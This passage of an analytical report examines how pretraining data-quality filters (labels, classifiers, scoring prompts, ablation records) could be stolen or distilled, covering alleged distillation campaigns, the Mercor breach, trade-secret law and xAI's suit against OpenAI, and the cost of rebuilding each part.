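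The technique has revealed more about chat models that learn from each other. Mansour and Heckel gave several models the questions from OpenHermes 2.5 and trained a classifier to tell their answers apart. The classifier worked well for most pairs, but for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 it was wrong 48.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. A much larger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time. The two models were easier to tell apart on questions from two other collections.

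This would make sense if DeepSeek had trained on GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes questions. To test this, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on 30,000 such answers. The large classifier's accuracy in telling the Qwen model from GPT-4o then fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. The result makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, since the two companies could have used similar data from elsewhere.

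### Labels from a rival's model

Training a model on a stronger model's output is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It alleges that they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

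*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's list of what DeepSeek allegedly sought from Claude. The list includes reasoning, politically safe answers to sensitive questions, and grading against a rubric, a written set of criteria. In the alleged grading, Claude acted as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training so that the good ones can be reinforced. Anthropic did not allege that DeepSeek had Claude score web pages for a quality filter, though that request would look much the same, with a page in place of an answer.

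DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, with just over 150,000 exchanges for all purposes. Interconnects considers that little for training a language model, but it would be plenty for a quality filter. AlOtaibi and colleagues needed only 100,000 labels, or about four pages per account if spread over 24,000 accounts. A company would have trouble spotting so few requests among ordinary customer traffic, especially since many businesses have legitimate reasons to grade documents.

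The evidence for these claims comes mainly from Anthropic, which made the accusations. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, the company relied on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Anthropic also said it had traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It lists reasoning, specialised optimisations and skills in particular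 fields as DeepSeek's targets, but not page grading. Labelling as many pages as Hugging Face did takes about 640 million tokens, mostly for reading the pages, so the alleged volume would be enough to label several sets of that size.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique. They object to its use on this scale to extract restricted capabilities, and say this has made the six companies' development much faster and their training cheaper. Whether such use is illegal is a separate question from whether it breaks a company's terms.

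Almeida and colleagues also got their Portuguese labels by sending pages to another company's model. Anyone who can use a model this way can have it score any pages by any criteria, so they don't need to steal labels that the same model wrote. But they still have to supply the scoring prompt, and they can't query a model that its developer hasn't released.

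## The Mercor breach and the xAI lawsuit

In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies AI developers with training data written and graded by experts. Its experts include engineers, lawyers and doctors, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). The breach is the most prominent public case in which outsiders may have obtained AI developers' labels and grading criteria.

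The hackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that programs use to send requests to different language models. Attackers used stolen credentials to publish two infected versions, which stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. TechInformed reported that the campaign had begun five days earlier with an attack on Trivy, a security scanner. Mercor confirmed in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to its experts in June, that it had used the infected software.

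### What the hackers took

The established hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records (Fortune, 2026). The samples it published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

Mercor has confirmed much less. It brought in the security firms Mandiant and Latacora to investigate, and said the breach had affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, according to the security news site teiss. Mercor (2026) also said on its website that the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers have its experts work on the customers' own platforms.

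The evidence that grading criteria leaked is weaker. The most detailed list, which remains unconfirmed, is on a personal blog by ajing, who worked from news articles and security research, not from the stolen files. The list describes 84 workspaces in Airtable, an online database service, with tables for task criteria, versions of scoring rubrics and quality-control specifications.

If the list is accurate, the criteria were a tiny part of the stolen data. The blog lists 211 GB for the main database, 939 GB for source code and about 3 TB for stored files such as interview videos and identity documents, which add up to roughly the four terabytes that Lapsus$ claimed.

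The blog also mentions more than a dozen dated copies of a rubric, made between August 2025 and January 2026. It argues that a competitor with only one copy would miss the lessons behind the revisions. But a thief with all the copies could see which criteria the developers had added, reworded or dropped, and the Slack messages might show why.

### How customers reacted

Meta paused its work with Mercor, a spokesperson confirmed in a press article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI continued its projects while investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data. Anthropic was also investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

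Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by late April (OECD, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, 2026). The suits mainly concern the workers' own data and how Mercor monitored them, not the developers' criteria. Mercor disputes the claims.

In June, Mercor said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months. This is hard to reconcile with Dina's report in July that Mercor had lost its business with Meta because of the breach. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, or Meta may have resumed some work.

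Investors did not seem put off, and by July Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of the previous October. It has since made plans to seek Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A rival can therefore openly buy expert labelling, though not another customer's criteria.

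### What carries over to web-page filters

Mercor's experts mostly produce data for the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. As far as anyone has reported, they don't label web pages for quality classifiers. The breach is still relevant to those classifiers because criteria and labels can leak through a supplier even when the developer's model weights stay safe on its own servers.

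A developer that builds a quality classifier may also depend on suppliers. It might hire contractors to choose the pages used to check an annotator model, since this takes human judgement. The contractors would then have both the pages and the instructions for judging them. If the developer rents its annotator model from another company, it sends that company the scoring prompt along with every page to be scored.

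Another supplier, Fireworks, which runs AI systems for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the second, hackers got in through a cloud provider that hosted its research machines and accessed datasets and other AI-related data, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

### What trade-secret law asks

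In the United States, a developer whose labels or classifier are stolen can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act or similar state laws. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by the litigator Sarah Tishler, sets out the basic requirements for a trade secret. The information must have economic value because others don't generally know it and can't easily find it out, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

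Even then, the owner has a claim only against someone who misappropriated the secret, for example by stealing it or by knowingly using a secret that someone else stole. Improper means of getting a secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. They don't include taking apart a product bought on the open market or working out the same thing independently. This law therefore doesn't stop a rival from writing its own scoring prompt and having a public model label Common Crawl pages, however closely the resulting filter resembles a private one.

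No court has applied these tests to a quality classifier, but they would probably work out roughly as follows.

| Part | Secrecy | Value from secrecy | Reasonable protection | Improper taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation labels | the scores can be secret even if the pages are public | low if a public model could write similar ones | harder if a supplier writes them | copying the file, but not writing new labels |
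| Classifier weights | only the developer's own part, not a public embedding model | depends on the lead over free classifiers | access limits, as for other model files | copying the file, but not training a substitute |
| Reference set of public datasets | the choice can be secret, but not the texts | high if rivals would not think of it | hard, because an employee can remember it | leaking the choice, but not testing the same datasets |
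| Pipeline code | the private parts only | depends on what public code lacks | access limits and confidentiality agreements | copying the code, but not writing a new program |

The owner of the labels could cite *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 appeals case about a database of insurance quotes. The court held that someone could misappropriate the collection even though each quote was public. The same reasoning could protect half a million scores attached to public web pages.

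The defendant would reply that anyone could easily produce such labels. At the $2.50 per GPU hour assumed earlier, labelling FineWeb-Edu's sample would cost around $1,000. This argument is good if the prompt is ordinary and the annotator is public, but weak if the labels come from an unreleased model or depend on a prompt that took months to develop.

The scoring prompt may separately qualify as a trade secret. Tishler describes a hypothetical engineer who leaves a company knowing which prompts best draw out another model's abilities, and suggests that this knowledge could be a trade secret. A scoring prompt that reliably picks out useful pages is much the same kind of knowledge.

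A court would have to separate the weights a developer created from those it downloaded. In a private classifier built like Hugging Face's, about 0.5% of the weights would be the developer's own. The law could still protect them because it sets no minimum size, but the developer could not claim the downloaded embedding model.

A reference set like DataComp-LM's is the hardest to keep secret. Its texts are public, so only the selection of texts could be secret. The owner would reveal that too by naming the sources in a published filename, as DataComp-LM's team did.

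An owner also has to tell the court exactly what the secret is. In 2023 a Texas court rejected a claim that described the secrets only as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "proprietary software". A developer could easily meet this requirement for a single line naming the datasets and the threshold, but not for a general skill at choosing good data.

### Why labels often go unprotected

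Companies often overlook labels and filtering tools when they decide what to protect, according to Matthew Kohel, a partner at the law firm Saul Ewing (Robertson, January 2026, *Proprietary AI data labels are often unprotected trade secrets*). This is his impression as a lawyer, and he gives no count of companies. Kohel was mostly discussing businesses that adapt existing models to their own data, for instance by labelling satellite images to predict supply problems, but his reasons apply to pretraining data too.

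Contracts are one weak point because many settle who owns the data but not who owns what people derive from it. Kohel advises companies to explicitly claim ownership of the labels, the annotations and the framework for filtering and labelling. Inside the company, he recommends confidentiality agreements, training, narrower access and a record of who opens sensitive files. He thinks much of the loss comes from carelessness, such as giving an AI agent access to more files than it needs because that is convenient.

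Ownership doesn't guarantee secrecy. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had developed her alleged secrets using ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the answers, but a California court found in January 2026 that she had voluntarily disclosed the information to OpenAI and could no longer call it secret.

A developer that has another company's model score its pages could face the same objection. Tishler writes that business accounts with confidentiality terms and a ban on training are much safer than consumer accounts, because courts have long accepted that a company can share secrets with a supplier under a confidentiality agreement. On that view, a developer that gave Mercor its criteria under such an agreement would not lose protection merely because Mercor had a breach, but could lose it if the criteria became widely available online.

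### xAI's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get xAI's trade secrets. The best-known is Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who allegedly uploaded xAI's entire code base to a personal cloud account. Beck Reed Riden recounts that another employee, Fraiture, allegedly copied source code and internal materials to a personal device before joining OpenAI. An entire code base would probably include the software that prepares training data, but the court never examined its contents.

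Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and had pointed only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). She let xAI try again but refused its request for six months to gather more evidence. In her view, xAI should have investigated properly before suing (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

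The new complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted secrets about Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other late-stage training methods that Li understood. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired any xAI secrets.

Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She reasoned that companies routinely ask candidates about past work and might risk a lawsuit each time if she ruled otherwise. At most, the complaint described OpenAI passively receiving information, which the Act does not prohibit, according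 to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

The ruling concerns OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether Li took anything. xAI is suing him separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, which it can get only if the judge finds that xAI sued in bad faith.

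Lin's reasoning matters for any secret small enough to mention in a job interview. A candidate answering an ordinary question about past work could describe a reference set and a threshold in one sentence. If the interviewer had not asked for anything confidential and had no reason to think the answer was secret, the former employer would have little chance of winning a suit against the new employer, though it could still sue the candidate.

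No public case appears to have centered on a data-quality classifier. The xAI dispute was about source code and later about training methods. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI over hardware designs. OpenAI has since alleged that a former employee took files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

### Proving that a stolen filter shaped a model

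If the xAI case had gone ahead, xAI would also have needed evidence that OpenAI used what the employees took. Tishler argues that use is unusually hard to prove with AI because even the developers don't fully understand how their models produce an answer. The Act also covers knowingly acquiring a stolen secret, so an owner can sometimes win without proving use, but the amount it can recover depends largely on what the rival gained.

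Courts accept indirect evidence. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, former WeRide employees had started a rival company, which demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after one of them left. An expert testified that nobody could have developed this independently in that time. The rival had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, a 2015 case, the evidence was that the rival's software had the same bugs as Autodesk's.

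The timing argument would rarely work for a quality classifier, because a small team can collect labels and train one within days. A rival that had a good filter soon after hiring someone could have built it independently. The argument would work better for stolen test results. A company would find it much harder to explain how it arrived at the same unusual data mix without the thousands of small training runs normally needed to find it.

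Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence. A copied classifier gives every page exactly the same score as the original, whereas one trained independently on new labels would give at least slightly different scores. A developer could also plant some wrong labels and look for them in a rival's files, as mapmakers have drawn invented streets to catch copiers.

But the owner could find such evidence only inside the rival's systems. The finished model would show little, because very different filters can produce about equally good models, as they did in NVIDIA's tests. Methods for recognising a dataset from a model's output can't establish theft either, since a rival might have built a similar dataset lawfully.

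Understanding the model is less of an obstacle for filters than Tishler's argument suggests, because a company's code and logs would normally record which classifier it ran and where the file came from. Courts can order a defendant to hand over these records in discovery, the stage when each side must share evidence, but only if the owner's complaint survives a motion to dismiss, and xAI's did not. Tishler therefore advises owners to investigate a rival's products, papers and patents before suing, and to demand early that the rival preserve its engineering records.

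### Whether distillation is misappropriation

Someone can get a rival's model to label pages without breaking into anything, so the question is whether using the model this way is itself improper. Tishler found no published decision directly on this point, and there are serious arguments on both sides.

One view is that distillation is ordinary reverse engineering. A competitor buys access to a model from its developer and studies the answers. Customers see those answers every day, so it is hard to call them secret. If the terms of service forbid this use, the developer may have a contract claim, but a breach of contract doesn't automatically make the answers a trade secret.

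The opposing view is that the secret is the ability inside the model, which took billions of dollars to develop. The owner deliberately keeps the model on its own servers, so customers can use it but can't inspect its inner workings. In *Compulife*, a bot collected over 43 million insurance quotes from a website in four days. The court said that collecting more data than any person could gather by hand "may well be" improper, even though anyone could look up quotes on the site. On this reasoning, systematically querying a model millions of times could be improper too.

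*Compulife* is an inexact match because the quotes came straight from the company's database, so enough of them amounted to a partial copy of it. A model's answers do not contain its weights, though someone can use them to train an imitation. The argument for misappropriation is stronger if the competitor also lied to get access, for example through fraudulent accounts like those Anthropic alleges, because the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

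Using a model to label pages for a quality classifier is a milder case. The Arabic team needed only 100,000 labels, which one person spending a minute on each page could write in about ten months of full-time work. *Compulife* involved 43 million quotes. The customer also supplies the pages and the prompt, and the major AI companies' terms usually give customers ownership of the output. The model's owner would probably have a better claim under its terms or its licence than under trade-secret law. The licence was also what worried NVIDIA about using Llama's output.

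A company accused of distillation might also say that it was only checking its own model. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and called it standard practice to use other AIs for validation. Distillation and validation both involve sending a model many questions and storing the answers, so the model's owner would need the accused company's internal records to show that the answers were used for training.

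The law is even less clear about developers who build on a public model, or filter their data with a public classifier, without knowing that whoever made it had broken another company's terms. The Act applies only to people who knew or had reason to know of the misappropriation, and courts have not yet decided how carefully a developer must check a file that anyone can download.

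## What each stolen part is worth to a thief

A thief gains from stealing a part only if it is better or cheaper than one the thief could build. Prices from late 2026 can be used to estimate the cost of building each part.

### Prices in late 2026

Most of the cost is time on H100 chips, which rented for about $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is 18% more than the $2.50 assumed so far. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists $4.50 for customers without a long-term commitment. The company, which rents out computing power, charged $3.85 until the end of September, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, so rebuilding doesn't always get cheaper with time. The estimates below use $2.95, or a range from $2.95 to $4.50.

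For the annotator model, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.66 per million tokens read and $1.98 per million tokens written. Both prices double during weekday peak hours. A large cloud company with its own H100s can run Llama 3.3 70B for as little as $0.22 per million tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar*.

### What each step costs

Labelling 460,000 pages means reading about 0.644 billion tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per page and a 400-token prompt each time. If the model writes 150 tokens per page, for a short justification and the score, that adds 0.069 billion. DeepSeek's off-peak charge would be:

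644 × $0.66 + 69 × $1.98 ≈ $560

The same job would cost about $1,120 at peak hours and about $160 on a cloud company's own chips. By default, V4 Pro reasons before it answers. At 1,000 tokens per page, this reasoning would add about $900 off-peak, so a developer would probably switch it off.

Labelling a whole dataset is expensive, even though labelling a sample is cheap. *LittleLearner* (2026), which describes selecting text at elementary-school level, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. That is $35 per million tokens of text, over 50 times DeepSeek's off-peak price for input tokens, so the estimate probably allows for long prompts or answers. Under the assumptions above, DeepSeek would charge about $1.6 million. Hugging Face's small classifier scored more than 11 times as much text in 6,000 H100 hours, which would now cost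 about $18,000.

NVIDIA's bucket tests cost more than either the sample or the scoring. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so testing all 20 buckets on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 50 billion tokens each, would take:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁹) × 20 = 4.8 × 10²² operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, this takes roughly 33,000 H100 hours. The true figure is probably higher, because one of the trillion-token runs by Su and colleagues used as much text as the 20 tests combined and took about 41,000 H100 hours.

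| Work | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling 460,000 pages | 0.71 billion tokens | $160 to $1,120 |
| Scoring FineWeb with Hugging Face's classifier | 6,000 H100 hours | $18,000 to $27,000 |
| Testing NVIDIA's 20 buckets | 33,000 to 41,000 H100 hours | $98,000 to $185,000 |
| FineWeb's ablation runs | about 80,000 H100 hours | $236,000 to $360,000 |

At the lower chip price, the ablation runs account for 93% of the combined cost of labelling, scoring and testing FineWeb, compared with 0.2% for the labels. These figures leave out storage and salaries, and a few months of an engineer's pay could easily exceed the cost of scoring.

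### Cheaper ways to test a filter

A rival could now run many of these tests for less money. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, trains it on another 10 billion, 30% of them from the data being tested, and compares it with the same model trained further on its usual mix. This takes about 110 H100 hours, or about $325, compared with 1,200 hours, or about $3,500, for training a new model on 100 billion tokens.

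The saving depends on already having the partly trained model. Training one would take about 13,000 H100 hours at the same rate, so a developer without one would have to run about a dozen tests to break even.

Smaller models are another option, though they are less reliable. *DataDecide* (2025) compares 25 training datasets and reports that, about 80% of the time, results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model. Its models and results are public, so anyone can compare these datasets without training anything.

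The result of a small test can also depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained models of 125 million parameters on DataComp-LM's dataset and on a version with stricter duplicate removal. The original won at one learning rate, and the stricter version won at a slightly higher one. To explain such reversals, they approximate how one training step changes the loss on a test text:

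change in loss ≈ −*ηa* + *η*²*c* / 2

Here *η* is the learning rate, *a* measures how well the step's direction suits the test text, and *c* measures how much a large step overshoots. Two invented datasets show how the better choice can change.

| Learning rate | Dataset A (*a* = 1, *c* = 8) | Dataset B (*a* = 0.8, *c* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0096 | −0.0079 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

Dataset A reduces the loss more than dataset B at the low learning rate but less at the high one. A thief who copied a table of test results without the learning rates could therefore pick the wrong dataset. When the small models were trained at a learning rate 30 times lower than usual, their results ranked 23 versions of training data in nearly the same order as results from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation above 0.95. A rival who used this method could get reliable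 results from small models without stealing anything.

### How good the annotator has to be

Labels from the strongest models would be hard to replace if only those models could judge pages well. Ali, Brack and colleagues tested this for educational value in *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025). They had 15 people rate 511 pages using Hugging Face's prompt, with three ratings per page, and measured how closely different models' rankings of the pages matched the human ranking.

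A Llama model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than all the others. The team chose Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B and Llama 3.3 70B as the best annotators from three model families. Anyone can download all three, and the 70-billion-parameter model was not clearly better than the two smaller ones, so a developer doesn't need a frontier model, at least for judging educational value.

The classifiers the team trained on these models' labels agreed with people slightly better, on average, than the models did. The team attributes this partly to the classifiers' finer scores and partly to the embedding model. The classifiers stopped improving at about 500,000 labels, so a thief who already had Hugging Face's 460,000 would gain little from stealing more of the same kind.

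Even good annotators use the scale differently, which helps explain why thresholds transfer poorly. Gemma 3 27B ranked pages best, but its exact scores matched human scores relatively poorly. In *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a study of data for later training stages, Qwen2 72B gave the top rating far more often than Llama 3.3 70B did. AlOtaibi and colleagues kept Arabic pages that scored 2 or more, while Hugging Face required a 3.

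### The seven parts compared

The costs below assume $2.95 per GPU hour, and the benefits come from different tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Part | Measured benefit | Cost to rebuild | What else the thief needs | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline code | 3.4 points of CORE from better extraction (DataComp-LM) | nothing if public code will do, otherwise mostly salaries | raw pages, processors, settings | slowly |
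| Classifier weights | 4 points of MMLU over no classifier (FineWeb-Edu) | under $1,200 with a known prompt | clean pages, computing for scoring, a threshold | over several years |
| Annotation labels | 0.9 points on average from the choice of annotator (Nemotron-CC) | $160 to $1,120 with a known prompt | an embedding model, then the same as for weights | over several years, faster if the annotator was unreleased |
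| Scoring prompt | no separate measurement | about $19,000 to test 20 versions | an annotator model | slowly, but a new annotator may need changes |
| Reference set | 3.5 to 6.3 points of CORE (DataComp-LM) | $2,800 to $44,000 to test four public sets | random pages from the thief's own pool | GPT-3's choice lasted about four years |
| Thresholds | 2.3 points of CORE (DataComp-LM) | $650 to $22,000 to test two more settings | the matching classifier and a similar pool | as soon as the classifier or pool changes |
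| Ablation records | none directly, but they guide the other choices | $236,000 (FineWeb) to $1.5 million (2,000 small models at Microsoft AI) | model sizes, learning rates and training lengths | quickly for small runs, slowly for large ones |

The estimate for the prompt assumes that a rival writes 20 versions and has a partly trained model to test them on. Each version needs $560 of labels and a $325 training run on 3 billion tokens of selected text. If the filter keeps 8% of the text, the rival has to score about 38 billion tokens to get those 3 billion, which costs another $45. The total is about $930 per version. Differences between similar prompts may be too small for single runs to detect, so the rival might have to repeat some runs.

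The low rebuilding costs for labels and weights apply to a rival that already has an equally good prompt. If a company's private prompt is much better than the public ones, the labels and weights made with it are better too, and a thief could benefit from them without seeing the prompt.

The 4 points listed for the weights come from a free classifier. A stolen private classifier is therefore worth only its lead over the free ones, such as Reflection's 1.35x advantage in compute efficiency.

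### Which parts can produce the others

A thief who has a scoring prompt and a good annotator can produce labels and train a classifier on them. The prompt is also more flexible than the classifier's weights, because the thief can adapt it to other languages and kinds of text.

Labels let a thief train a new classifier on a better embedding model. Ali and colleagues processed about 11,000 pages per minute on one A100, the predecessor of the H100, so embedding 460,000 pages would take about 42 minutes. Their embedding model is slower than the one Hugging Face used, and scoring all of FineWeb with it would take about 33,000 A100 hours. Rescoring the dataset with an upgraded classifier can therefore cost far more than the labels did.

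Labels can also supply a reference set, and Wang, Fu and colleagues used Hugging Face's highest-scoring pages as one. Recovering the prompt from labels is harder, but a thief could try different prompts on the same pages and keep the one whose scores best match the stolen ones. Software can do much of this work. *LittleLearner* describes using two programs, DSPy and OpenEvolve, to refine scoring prompts automatically. If the company also saved the annotator's written justifications, the thief could read many of the criteria directly.

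A thief with the classifier's weights can label any number of new pages, but only approximately, and a copy trained on those labels inherits the original's mistakes. Repeating the process doesn't fix this. When Wang, Fu and colleagues trained each new classifier on the previous one's predictions, the first round helped, but further rounds brought no improvement and sometimes made the resulting language models worse.

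A thief needs only a reference set to train a fastText classifier in minutes. The ablation records might show which reference set and threshold worked best, but they don't contain the texts or the labels.

Pipeline code contains the thresholds and other settings only if developers wrote them into it. Hugging Face's published scripts include FineWeb's settings, but a company may keep its own in separate configuration files. A thief who took only the code would then get a general filtering program without the company's settings. But developers often keep a prompt next to the code that uses it, as Hugging Face did with its classifier, so a thief who copies a whole code repository may also get the prompt.

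### The value of knowing what failed

The code shows what a team chose, but usually not what it tried and rejected. A thief who saw that FineWeb's code removes duplicates within each crawl might try to improve the results by removing them across all crawls, as Penedo and colleagues first did. Repeating their comparison would take about 28,000 H100 hours, or $83,000.

Records of failed attempts can also narrow a thief's search. With Hugging Face's records, a competitor would not need to test 13 rejected filtering rules or the reasonable-sounding method of averaging three annotators' scores, which led to worse data.

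But a method that failed in one pipeline can work in another. NVIDIA removed duplicates across all its crawls and still built a dataset that trained strong models. A rival who knew only that this had failed at Hugging Face might have ruled it out.

Results can also reverse when training lasts longer. In a comparison by Wang, Fu and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu did better than FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens, but FineWeb was ahead after 380 billion. A list of failures is therefore most useful if it includes the details of each test, and it is less reliable for a thief who plans much longer training runs.

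### How labels lose their value

Labels can stay useful for years, as NVIDIA's have. Wang, Fu and colleagues likewise reused Hugging Face's 2024 labels in 2025. The labelled pages may become outdated sooner than their scores, because Hugging Face's sample came from a single crawl in early 2024 and can't include newer kinds of spam.

Once a public model can write equally good labels from a known prompt, stealing the labels saves a thief only about $560. They are then no longer worth stealing, though they remain useful for much longer.

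New labels may also be better, since a newer model might avoid some of the errors that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced to Llama's.

### Three possible thieves

**A university group** wants to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which costs about $3,500. If it stole a classifier that, like Reflection's, had a 1.35-fold advantage over DataComp-LM's, it could reach the same result with about 26% less training and save $920. But to keep the best 10%, it would first have to score a trillion tokens, which would cost about $1,200 even if the stolen classifier were as fast as Hugging Face's. The group would do better to download DataComp-LM's filtered dataset for free.

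A stolen reference set might suit this group better, because fastText needs no GPUs. Scoring 15 trillion tokens with it takes about 80,000 processor hours. Nebius rents a machine with four virtual processors for about $0.13 an hour, so scoring a trillion tokens would cost less than $200. The theft would be worthwhile if the stolen set produced a better filter than the free one and saved more on training than the scoring cost.

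**A well-funded developer** plans to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. At the speed of NVIDIA's runs, training would take about 615,000 H100 hours and cost $1.8 million. If the same advantage held at this scale, the stolen classifier would save about $470,000, far more than the cost of scoring the pages.

The developer's gain from the theft depends on what it could have achieved alone. It can run open-weight annotators and test 20 prompts for about $19,000. If one of those prompts worked as well as the stolen filter, the theft would save only that $19,000. If none beat the free classifiers, the theft would be worth up to $470,000. This developer gains most from stealing the private prompt, or labels or weights made with it, and has little use for labels that anyone could produce.

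**A frontier company** already has its own code, classifiers and annotators. A stolen classifier could still help a little, since Wang, Fu and colleagues found that pages chosen by several classifiers consistently improved their models. But the company could probably get much of this benefit by training another classifier itself.

The results of large training runs would be worth far more to a rival. Repeating Microsoft AI's large comparison of two data mixes, for example, would take an estimated 3.8 million H100 hours and cost about $11 million. A rival could read a few lines of text and learn that the smaller runs had favoured the wrong mix, but it would still have to check whether its own data had the same problem with near-duplicates.

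### What developers should protect

File size is a poor guide to what needs protection. An alarm for unusually large transfers would miss a stolen scoring prompt or spreadsheet of test results.

Records of large training runs, including failed ones, deserve the strictest protection, the same as model weights, because the runs cost millions of dollars to repeat and a reader can remember the main findings. Thresholds, quality levels and data mixes that result from such runs deserve similar care.

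A scoring prompt that clearly beats the public ones also needs protection, as do its earlier versions, any human-rated pages used to test it, and the labels and weights made with it. If the prompt and annotator are both public, the labels need much less protection. The weights still need some, because an attacker could use them to work out which harmful pages would pass the filter.

The names of the sources in a reference set may be as sensitive as the texts. A developer can give its classifier files neutral names and keep the list of sources elsewhere. Code for extracting text or removing duplicates can have looser controls if public tools do the same job and the prompts and settings are stored separately.

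Restricting access to test results can also waste money, because employees who can't see that a test failed may run it again. A test on 350 billion tokens takes about 4,000 H100 hours, or $12,000. A reasonable compromise is to share the results of small runs with the whole data team and limit the results of the largest runs to the people who choose the final training mix.
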